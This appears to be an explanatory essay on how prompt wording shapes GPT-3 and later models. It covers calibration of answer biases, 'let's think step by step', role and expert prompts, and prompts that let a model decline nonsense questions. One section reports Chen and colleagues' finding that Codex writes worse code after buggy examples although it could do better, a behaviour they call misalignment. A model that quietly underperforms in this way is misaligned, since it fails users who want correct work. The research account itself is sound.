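- It favours answers near the end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favours words that are common in its training text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set contained equal numbers of each.

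All three make some answers more likely regardless of the review, and Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would then give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but after one pair of examples GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by its probability after "N/A". Suppose a new review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative".

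The correction raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic, with no examples in the prompt, from 43.9% to 73.9%. It changed only the rule for turning the model's probabilities into an answer, so the first score had greatly understated how well GPT-3 could tell the topics apart. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy stayed at 57.8%, perhaps because GPT-3 had little ability at that task.

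The swing from 54.3% to 93.4% comes from the 2.7-billion-parameter model. On the same film reviews, the 175-billion-parameter model averaged 93.6% with four examples, and its accuracy typically varied by only about 3 points from one set of examples to another. The larger model was much less consistent on other tasks. Its accuracy on the news articles varied by about 11 points, and its average on a task of sorting questions by type fell from 60.2% with four examples to 45.6% with eight.

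These biases complicate the idea of task location. An example shows the model what the task is, but it also makes a particular answer more likely, and that answer may be wrong for the next question.

### "Let's think step by step"

Some hints also work by changing how much computing the model does before it answers. GPT-3 produces each token with one pass through its network. When a prompt ends in "The answer is", the next token has to begin the answer, so the model must do the whole calculation in that pass. If it writes out some steps first, they become part of the text it continues, and later passes can use the results. Reynolds and McDonell compare this to giving a person scratch paper.

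Kojima and colleagues tested the idea with a single phrase. They put each question after "Q:", wrote "A: Let's think step by step." below it, and let the model continue. They then added the model's own text to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number that came next as the answer. In the comparison prompt, the phrase about the answer came directly after the question. Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, effectively at a temperature of zero.

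| Task | Immediate answer | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic stories) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder arithmetic stories) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Following three objects as people swap them | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| AddSub (mostly one-step sums) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

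The gains are large on problems that take several steps, but there are none on single-step problems, as the scratch-paper explanation predicts. Solved examples with only a question and an answer raised the MultiArith score to just 33.8%. They show the model what is wanted but give it no more room to work out the answer. Eight examples that included written steps raised the score to 93.0%.

Kojima and colleagues also tried other phrases in the same position on MultiArith:

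| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% |

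The controls show that not just any extra text would have helped. The most informative entry is "First,", which did almost as well as the best phrase even though it contains no instruction to think or be careful. This is presumably because a text that begins an answer with "First," usually goes on to list steps. The phrase makes steps the likely continuation, as any good frame does, and the steps then improve the answer.

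Writing out reasoning steps improves accuracy only if the model usually gets the steps right. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the original davinci's MultiArith score from 3.3% to 19.0%. It made no real difference with the three smaller base models, which all stayed below 3%.

Even a capable model could reach the correct answer and then change it to a wrong one by adding an unnecessary step. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and uses all but 4 on a ferris wheel. The model correctly calculated that the ride cost 81 dollars, but then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had paid for all the tickets and answered 36. Kojima and colleagues found that such errors were typical when the prompt "Let's think step by step" failed.

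In an earlier example from Reynolds and McDonell, working in steps did not help. The prompt defined f(x) as x*x, asked for f(f(3)), and continued with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." The correct answer is 81, since f(3) is 9. At a temperature of zero, davinci wrote that f(f(3)) was f(3*3), turned this into 3*3*3, and got 27. On the next line it correctly stated that f(3) is 9, but gave 27 again. By that point 27 was already in the text, and Reynolds and McDonell warn that once a model has committed to an answer, further reasoning only rationalises it.

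The phrase that asks for the final answer can matter as much as the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 12.7% with the comparison prompt and 54.8% with the step-by-step phrase. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so a score of 12.7% suggests that most of the outputs contained no usable yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues ended the comparison prompt with a plain "The answer is", accuracy rose to 54.3% without any steps, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain.

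### The phrase on later models

*To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2025 conference paper, combined the results of more than 100 papers on written reasoning with new tests of 14 models. Writing out reasoning steps helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This agrees with the pattern Kojima and colleagues found on one model.

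Since late 2024, AI companies have sold reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem step by step before answering, without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, says that "think step by step" is unnecessary for reasoning models and can sometimes make the results worse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends removing most step-by-step directions from old prompts. Developers now use a setting that runs from "none" to "xhigh" to choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI publishes no scores with and without the phrase, so it is unclear how often the phrase does harm.

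Models still need written steps when their reasoning is switched off. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, with reasoning off on questions about a passage. The model scored 87.4% when the passage came first and 75.5% when it came after the question and answer options. A language model processes text from left to right, so in the second order it processes the options before it reaches the passage. Asking for written steps cut the gap from about 12 points to 2.

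### Sensitivity to layout in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about how far larger and better-trained models have overcome this sensitivity to wording and layout. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews evidence that they have not. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capitals and spacing. In tests by Cao and colleagues (2024), the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, varied slightly more across wordings than the 7-billion-parameter version did. But *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, though still affected by it, and no format was best for both models.

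*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. Some versions had typos, missing words or stray spaces, some had quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and some were paraphrases by another model. The table gives the average loss in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful alteration of each kind.

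| Model | Typos and other damage to words | Padding around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones. Their figures support this for typos but not for padding, the only column purely about layout. Adding a few quotation marks or blank lines lowered the small Llama model's score by more than 20 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than 2.

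Each figure reports the worst of several alterations, so a typical one lowers accuracy less. The two commercial models date from 2025, their makers have since released stronger ones, and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning. More reasoning may not prevent these losses, however. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its steps, it got more questions right, but its average loss from damaged wording fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

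Part of the remaining effect still comes from answers that a scoring program can't use. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) put seven tasks into five kinds of layout and collected 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models. Some models were far more sensitive to layout than others, and much of the difference in accuracy between layouts came from outputs in which the program couldn't find an answer. The same problem probably explains the 12.7% on StrategyQA.

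Requiring a particular output format can also lower accuracy on hard problems. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that most commercial models lost little or no accuracy when required to give structured answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that their tests were too easy to show the effect. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, requiring a format lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 5.3 points. Lee and colleagues found that models recover most of any loss if they reason first and format the answer afterwards.

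The order of examples had a large effect in 2021 but matters less in long prompts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites work in which models with room for hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to their order.

Sadrieh's own experiments explain why the search for one best wording keeps failing. In four models, the largest source of variation was the combination of a particular wording and a particular question. It accounted for 54% of the variation on average and more than 70% on some tasks. Hardly any wording was the best or worst for every question. A prompt that raises the average score therefore still makes some answers worse, and someone with a single question can't tell from the average which wording will suit it.

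## What does giving GPT-3 a role or an expertise do to its answer?

A role prompt says who is speaking or answering, so it gives GPT-3 evidence about the author of the text it is continuing, much as a label such as "Q:" gives evidence about the kind of document. People who know a subject write about it differently from people who don't, and they are right more often. A model has to learn such differences to predict text well. A line that introduces an expert therefore makes GPT-3 more likely to produce the kind of answer an expert would write.

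### The parts of a role prompt

If a prompt contains only the question "Why does bread go stale?", GPT-3 might continue with more kitchen questions, the opening of an article or a reply from someone who is guessing. Bread goes stale mainly because its starch, which softens in the oven, slowly turns back into crystals, even in a sealed bag, but many people would say that it dries out. The table adds to the prompt one piece at a time, using invented wording.

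| Part | Text added to the prompt | What becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | "Anna Marsh answers a reader's question." | More questions, or text in which nobody answers |
| Expertise | "She is a food chemist who studies bread." | Guesses and folk explanations |
| Audience | "The reader is nine years old." | Technical terms and references to journals |
| Format | "Her answer is two sentences long." | An essay, or a long anecdote before the answer |
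| First words | "Bread goes stale because" | A greeting, a question in return or a change of subject |

The first line makes an answer likely but gives no reason to expect a good one, since Anna Marsh could be a comedian with a newspaper column. The second line provides that reason. The third may partly undo the effect of the second, because explanations for children leave things out and use simplifications like "it dries out".

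The first words of the answer constrain GPT-3 most, because it has to continue the same sentence. "Bread goes stale because" makes it give an explanation but doesn't determine which one. If the user also types "it dries out", GPT-3 will probably explain drying, even if the prompt mentions food chemistry. Typing "the starch" would supply much of the answer, so the user couldn't test whether GPT-3 can produce it without help.

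One sentence can cover several of these parts. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, put the same line above its multiple-choice tests: "A highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI answers multiple-choice questions". This line supplies a speaker, an expertise and a format. The parts can also overlap. Reynolds and McDonell advise that, in general, more redundancy in support of the wanted behaviour is better.

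### A calculation with two kinds of author

Suppose that experts write 20% of the answers to a certain kind of question. When GPT-3 continues the text as an expert would, it is right 95% of the time, and when it continues as anyone else would, it is right 60% of the time. With these invented figures, its overall accuracy is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67

Now add a role line that raises the experts' share to 70%:

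0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845

Accuracy rises from 67% to 84.5%, though the new line adds no facts about the subject.

To raise the experts' share from 20% to 70%, the line must, by Bayes' rule, be about nine times as likely to appear above an expert's answer as above anyone else's. If it were only three times as likely, the experts' share would rise to 43% and accuracy to 75%. This is a reason to be wary of extravagant roles, since real experts seldom introduce themselves as the greatest genius in the world and characters in comic sketches do.

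If s is the experts' share, accuracy in this example is 0.60 + 0.35 × s. The 0.35 is the accuracy gap between GPT-3's imitations of experts and of other authors, which may be much smaller than the gap between real experts and other people. A role can only select knowledge that the model already has. If a food chemist knows a fact about starch that the training text hardly mentions, GPT-3's imitation of a food chemist would be no more accurate about it than its imitation of anyone else. The gap would then be zero, and a role line would only make the wrong answers sound more professional.

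A role could still help GPT-3 with a problem that takes several steps, because experts often write out their working. The role would then have the same effect as adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

The calculation applies to completions sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0, if there were only one possible wrong answer and each answer were a single token, GPT-3 would be right with or without the role line, since the correct answer has a 67% probability even without it. The role line would matter only if a misconception were the more likely answer without it. For example, if the non-experts were right just 30% of the time, the correct answer would have a probability of 43% without the role line and 75.5% with it, so the line would change the answer from wrong to right.

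Later models show some signs of the same pattern. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that average accuracy on the MMLU exam rose with the education level of the persona in the prompt. But *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that personas make models fabricate more.

### Famous people and familiar situations

When a set of qualities is hard to describe in a line or two, Reynolds and McDonell suggest using a well-known character or situation to stand for it, which they call a "memetic proxy". For example, a user could address a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi, Ayn Rand (a novelist who defended self-interest) or Eliezer Yudkowsky (who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI). Each name implies values and assumptions about what the question means that might otherwise take paragraphs to explain.

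Reynolds and McDonell's example of a situation is a conversation between a teacher and a student. It suits a user who wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes. Asking for these behaviors directly can produce the comic dialogue with an exasperated partner described earlier. A lesson implies all three behaviors, and Reynolds and McDonell expect them to last longer there because the situation keeps reinforcing them.

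A drawback is that the user can't choose which of a role's qualities GPT-3 adopts. Someone who wants only Gandhi's view of violence will also get his manner of speaking, and perhaps sayings that websites wrongly attribute to him. Someone who wants a teacher's explanation may also get exercises, because teachers in books set them. Reynolds and McDonell recommend proxies based on their experience with GPT-3 and give no scores with and without them. The only role they measured, the "masterful French translator", raised the score by 3 points on one model and didn't raise it on the other.

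The user whose literary parodies kept turning into book reviews had expected to need fine-tuning before GPT-3 could imitate their own essays. But writing "A new essay by", followed by their name and website, was enough, and the names of other well-known bloggers worked too. This can work only for writers whose style GPT-3 learned in training, and only the user judged the likeness.

Changing the implied author can also change what an answer claims. Lin and colleagues (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked the largest GPT-3 model what harmful policies the US government had hidden from the public. When the prompt presented the answer as part of a blog post, the model wrote that the government had spied on the public. When the prompt told it to be truthful, it named the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which US health officials left hundreds of Black men untreated. When the prompt contained sample answers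 in the style of a conspiracy theorist, it wrote that the government had hidden the truth about the 9/11 attacks, the Kennedy assassination and the moon landing. Lin and colleagues chose these examples to show how much the answers could vary, so the examples don't show how often a prompt changes an answer this much.

### The Expert Generator

A user who doesn't know which expert to name can leave the choice to GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a template for this in the form of a short story. The narrator types a question into a machine called the Expert Generator, which will simulate the person best qualified to answer it, "dead or alive, real or fictional". The template works in stages:

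1. The story breaks off after "the expert must be", and GPT-3 describes the qualifications needed.
2. The machine beeps and displays a name, which GPT-3 supplies.
3. The narrator puts the original question to that person, and GPT-3 writes the reply.

The description in the first stage becomes part of the prompt for the second, so it should help GPT-3 choose a suitable name. Reynolds and McDonell tried the template on the question of what humankind should do to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, meaning it does what people want. The story said that the expert must be someone who had thought a lot about AI and its alignment, and the name on the screen was Elon Musk.

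The story's narrator, who expected a philosopher or a computer scientist, is surprised and lists Musk's companies. Choosing Musk makes sense as a prediction of text. By 2020, journalists had quoted him on the dangers of AI for years, while alignment researchers were little known outside their field. GPT-3 could only learn from its training text whose name tends to appear at such a point in a text, and it had no way to check anyone's competence.

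This affects every role prompt that relies on the word "expert". In the two-author calculation, the experts were by definition usually right. A role line leads GPT-3 to imitate the people whom texts treat as experts, and on some subjects those are different people. Naming a specific qualification, such as years of research on bread, probably reduces the problem, because fewer celebrities fit the description.

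A well-chosen expert doesn't always lead GPT-3 to a correct answer. When the question was why the sky is blue, the template produced the astronomer Carl Sagan, who correctly explained that air scatters blue light the most. For the problem f(f(3)) with f(x) = x*x, which GPT-3 had got wrong when working in steps, it produced the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann. The narrator asked him several times, and each time he stared back in silence. The role was ideal, but GPT-3 still didn't solve the problem, and the story form allowed a continuation with no answer.

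### A test with short stories

arr.am's *GPT-3*, a July 2020 blog post by Arram Sabeti, compares four ways of introducing the same story. Each prompt had an opening line, then the title "They Come From The Earth" and an invented author, John Vickersonik. Only the opening line changed. The first prompt introduced "an award winning short story" and the second simply "a short story". The third opened with an amateur's plea, "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and the fourth gave the source as fanfiction.net, a site where amateurs publish their stories.

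Sabeti listed the four openings from best to worst by the quality of story he expected, and published the first five stories from each. He left out four of the 24 completions because they were other kinds of text, such as a summary or a copyright notice.

The results matched his expectations. In one of the "award winning" stories, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one from the fanfiction prompt, children find cockroaches in the ground and run home to tell their parents, who call scientists. He also found more spelling and grammar mistakes in the fanfiction stories. The narrator of one "plz enjoy" story begins by insisting that it is all true and happened to his family in 1999, as an amateur might in a post.

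This is better evidence than a single striking completion, because Sabeti kept everything else in the prompt the same and didn't pick the best stories. But it is still a demonstration rather than a measurement. He gave no scores and judged the quality himself, knowing which prompt had produced each story and which he expected to do better. The two groups also overlap in quality. One of the fanfiction stories is competent science fiction about a colonel on a space station, and Sabeti remarks on its plausible new name for an alien race. A proper measurement would need many more stories, judged by readers who didn't know which prompt each came from.

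### Poor text in the prompt

If GPT-3 writes better after signs of a skilled author, it should write worse after signs of a careless one. The user who tried the essay prompts warned others to avoid typos, reasoning that people who make many spelling mistakes tend to make other mistakes too, so a prompt full of typos makes a foolish continuation more likely. The user based this on experience with GPT-3 and gave no measurements. Recent models do lose accuracy when a question contains typos, but this doesn't confirm the explanation, because the typos may simply make the question harder to understand.

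Code allows a cleaner test because a program can check whether it works. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on Codex, GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on public code. They used 158 small programming problems, each with a task description and automatic tests. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One solution is meant to list the planets between two given planets, but it returns an empty list if the first is farther from the Sun than the second.

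Codex then tried to solve each of the 158 problems under three conditions. The prompt contained three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or no examples. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped a little but didn't close the gap. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. Chen and colleagues show the pass rates in a graph but don't give them as percentages.

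This controlled measurement is relevant to roles because the bugs were evidence that whoever wrote the file makes mistakes. They were in finished solutions to other problems, so they didn't prevent Codex from solving the new one. The effect of size also fits, since a larger model should be better at recognising subtly bad code and continuing in the same way.

Chen and colleagues also considered whether buggy code is so unusual that it confuses the model. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the training data contained plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of mistake. Codex may also have copied particular habits from the examples, such as neglecting edge cases, without estimating the programmer's general skill. Their test doesn't distinguish copying habits from estimating skill.

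They call the result misalignment, meaning that the model could do what the user wants but does something else. As one remedy, they suggest labeling the training code by quality and then asking for code with the "high quality" label. The label would be a role line whose meaning the model had learned directly in training.

A later experiment found much larger losses, but it is weaker evidence about whether models imitate careless programmers. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models the first part of a program with one operator reversed, such as a plus changed to a minus. CodeGen, a model with 2 billion parameters, passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it continued the original code and 3.1% when it continued the altered code. With only the task description and the start of the function, it passed 9.3%.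 The bug was in the program that the model had to finish. The model could often have worked around it, but that is harder than writing a clean solution, so the low score doesn't prove that the model was imitating a careless programmer.

### Naming an author and showing an author's work

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of a role by changing the author's name at the top of a file. They had GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, write a function that removes an email address from a database. A careless version allows SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The table shows how many of Copilot's suggestions had this weakness.

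| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Author: Andrey Petrov, who wrote a very popular Python library | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Author: Hammond Pearce, who led the research | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Misspelled words throughout | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Task description reworded, same meaning | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| "in a secure manner" added to the description | 10 of 25 | 40% |
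| A safe database function added above | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| A vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 | 94% |

The first four rows fit the author theory but are weak evidence for it. The famous programmer's name lowered the share of vulnerable code, while Pearce's less famous name and the misspellings raised it. With only 25 suggestions, however, chance alone typically shifts a share of 24% by about 9 points in either direction, so the drop from 24% to 16% could easily be luck. The rewording had no bearing on the author's skill, yet it raised the share to 40%, so the increases with Pearce's name and the misspellings are not very remarkable. Pearce and colleagues warn that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions.

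That doubt doesn't apply to the last two rows. A single neighbouring function moved the share to nearly zero or nearly 100%, whereas a request for secure code did not reduce it at all. A function shows how someone writes code, while a name is only indirect evidence of it. The function also supplies a pattern to copy, which probably explains much of the effect. This suggests that GPT-3 users may get more from writing a paragraph as an expert would than from adding a line that announces the expert.

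*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) looked inside language models for an estimate of the author's skill, which none of these tests did. Its models had learned chess from written records of games. Some games in the experiment began with 20 random moves, which made them look like games between very weak players. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, classified the players as low-skilled in 99.4% of these games.

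Adding a pattern associated with strong players to the models' internal activity made the larger of the two win 2.6 times as many games with random openings against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. The smaller model won twice as many. The same change improved play only slightly in games that began normally. The random openings had evidently led the models to play below their ability, and the change restored part of that ability without further training. These were small models trained only on chess, so the result shows that next-token training can produce such an estimate of skill, but not that GPT-3 had one.

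## Can a hint stop GPT-3 from making up answers?

A hint that lets GPT-3 say "I don't know", or decline in some other way, makes it invent fewer answers but also makes it decline some questions it could have answered. The balance between these effects depends on the wording of the hint and the examples around it. People began to find this out in July 2020, after a blog post collected GPT-3's answers to absurd questions.

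### Confident answers to nonsense

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 questions to see whether its answers could pass for a person's. He used OpenAI's suggested prompt for question answering, which contained five factual questions with correct answers, on subjects such as life expectancy and past presidents. He added his own questions below them.

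GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions. It answered that a giraffe has two eyes and correctly named the player Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. But it also answered that the sun has one eye, that Lacker's foot has two, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it wrote that it did.

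Some of the wrong answers were close to real facts. Lacker asked who was president of the United States in 1700, 1650, 1620 and 1600, before the country existed. GPT-3 named William Penn, Richard Bennett, James I and Elizabeth I, who all had some authority over the American colonies or the country that founded them. Lacker called these good guesses.

The prompt helps explain why GPT-3 never objected to nonsense questions. All five of its example questions were sensible, and each had a confident answer in a full sentence, so a reply saying that a question made no sense would have broken the pattern. Lacker pointed out that the prompt contained no nonsense questions and linked to people who had got better results with other prompts.

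Nick Cammarata of OpenAI told Lacker that "it's all about the prelude before the conversation". He thought GPT-3 was completing the text as a fictional AI would, so the prompt had to specify what that AI could and couldn't do. His prelude introduced a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two examples of nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to the question about bonks. Such prompts became known as uncertainty prompts, and by 2022 OpenAI's own question-answering preset in the Playground used the same method, with "Unknown" as the permitted reply.

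### Sabeti's 51 questions

Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and might have been lucky. Arram Sabeti checked this in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He began with the probabilities behind the reply about bonks. The token "yo" had a probability of 36%, and the next most likely token, "A", had 17.5% and led to "A quoit has two bonks." GPT-3 would therefore reply "yo be real" every time at a temperature of zero, but in only about a third of runs at a temperature of 1. Sabeti ran his tests at zero, so his totals count a correct reply as a full success even if it was only narrowly the most likely one.

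His prompt kept the prelude and added 13 solved examples after it, eight sensible and five nonsensical. He then asked several kinds of questions and noted whether GPT-3 treated each one as sensible or as nonsense.

| Kind of question | Example | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
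| Physically impossible | Can a human swallow an elephant whole? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How many kidneys does a pencil have? | 14 of 15 |

In all, GPT-3 correctly classified 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible. The only nonsense question it accepted was a request for the volume of a square, a mistake that people make too.

GPT-3 got its perfect score on common facts only after Sabeti changed the prompt. At first it answered "How does a computer hard drive work?" with "yo be real", which was twice as probable as the next choice. Sabeti noticed that the only two examples in his prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense, so the word itself was evidence of nonsense. He added two sensible examples, on changing a tire and on how a radio works. GPT-3 then explained that a hard drive stores data on a spinning disk, and "yo" was no longer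 among the ten most probable tokens. The fix may not work as well for other kinds of questions, since "How does a radio work?" has almost the same form as the question that failed.

Other examples caused similar errors. The prompt included "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" as an example of nonsense, and GPT-3 then rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" It also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", presumably because of the example about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen. Sabeti wrote these questions to resemble his examples and left them out of the totals.

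The score on unknowable questions is a poor measure of how often GPT-3 makes up answers. Sabeti was testing whether GPT-3 recognised a question as sensible, so he counted it as a success when GPT-3 wrote that the New York Yankees would win the 2055 World Series, and as an error when it replied "yo be real" to a request for the Gmail password of Larry Page, Google's co-founder. A user who wanted to avoid made-up answers would score both the other way round. GPT-3 also gave wrong answers to some questions it recognised as sensible. It got four of the six questions about physical impossibilities wrong, and wrote that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox.

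Part of the trouble was that the prompt gave GPT-3 only one way to decline, whether the question was nonsense or GPT-3 didn't know the answer. Sabeti suggested trying to teach it the difference, and someone attempted this two years later.

### Hofstadter's questions and two replies

In June 2022 *The Economist* published the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 what fried eggs eat for breakfast (it answered "toast and fruit") and how many pieces of sound there are in a typical cumulonimbus cloud (around 1,000). When they asked why the number of President Obama's friends isn't prime, GPT-3's reason was that "he is not a prime number".

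Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 didn't know that it had no idea what it was saying. He argued that there were no concepts behind them, only a vast amount of absorbed text. He quoted the questions and answers but not the rest of the prompt, the settings or the model version. He later changed his view of such systems considerably, as the title of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* indicates.

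A writer using the name rictic soon posted a reply that tested a prompt with no solved examples. In it, rictic told GPT-3 to expect a series of questions, and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and answer questions about things that had actually happened. rictic flipped a coin before each question to decide whether it would be real or nonsense, and published the first and only run in full. GPT-3 reliably distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's questions from the real ones. rictic also noted that one of Hofstadter and Bender's questions, about the record for walking across the English Channel, was not pure nonsense, since a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly all the way through the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

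Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) also found the hint ambiguous, because people say things like "yo be real" both when a question is absurd and when nobody could be expected to know the answer. He therefore allowed three replies and gave one example of each: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense.

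GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions are meaningful and fairly easy. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It did reply "yo be real" when he asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. When it attempted an answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis published every question he tried with this prompt and concluded that GPT-3 told the three categories apart better than chance, but not reliably.

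He also ran some of the questions with rictic's original wording. GPT-3 again replied "yo be real" to the questions that had got that reply before, but it gave wrong answers to those it had previously answered with "I don't know". This is the most direct evidence in the exchange that permission to admit ignorance prevents invented answers, since GPT-3 did not simply switch to declining with "yo be real" when the permission was removed. But the permission also led GPT-3 to decline easy questions, such as the one about clarinets. It could probably have got at least some of these right if the prompt had pushed it to guess.

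Another reader tried a variation and found that GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to sensible but obscure questions, such as who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were and how large the nineteenth-century writer Lysander Spooner's childhood home was. The user who had fixed the straying parodies blamed this largely on poor sampling, since one bad completion makes further bad ones more likely. When that user set "best of" to 20, which keeps only the most probable of 20 completions, GPT-3 wrote that there was no record of the size of Spooner's house, or of any undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa.

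Better sampling removed only some of the failures. In the new run, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants can fit in one Tesla, a question it had answered correctly in the first run. It also began five answers in a row with "There is no record". The first reader then added "don't know" as a third permitted reply. When asked about Harding's great-grandparents, GPT-3 replied "don't know" in one run and "yo be real" in another that had the questions in a different order. Nobody ran the prompts often enough to tell how much of this was chance.

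The tests also used different models, as far as anyone can tell.

| Test | Model | Ways to decline in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lacker, 2020 | "GPT-3", probably davinci | None |
| Sabeti, 2020 | "GPT-3", probably davinci | "yo be real" |
| Hofstadter and Bender, 2022 | Not stated | Not stated |
| rictic, 2022 | text-davinci-002 | "yo be real" |
| Davis, 2022 | Not stated | "yo be real", "I don't know" |

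OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, which may be why rictic's hint worked without any examples. If Hofstadter and Bender used the same model, the difference between their results and rictic's comes from how the prompt was framed, but if they used davinci, some of the difference may come from text-davinci-002's extra training.

### How much of the work does the hint do?

One reader of rictic's post objected that the hint makes the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without the hint a model should assign a very low probability to a question being nonsense, which the reader guessed would be about 1 in 10,000. A prompt that announces nonsense questions might raise this to about one third before the model has seen the question.

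Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose the model needs to be 80% confident that a question is nonsense before it says "yo be real", which means odds of 4 to 1. If its credence before reading the question is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999, the question's wording has to be about 40,000 times (4 × 9,999) more likely if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. If its credence starts at one third, or odds of 1 to 2, the wording has to be only 8 times (4 × 2) more likely.

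The objector thought that evidence of 8 to 1 could come from simple tricks. "Prime number" and "Obama" belong to different subjects, so a question containing both is probably odd, and a program could detect this without understanding numbers or presidents. Evidence of 40,000 to 1 would require something closer to understanding. The objector suggested that this is why Hofstadter was right to ask his questions without a warning.

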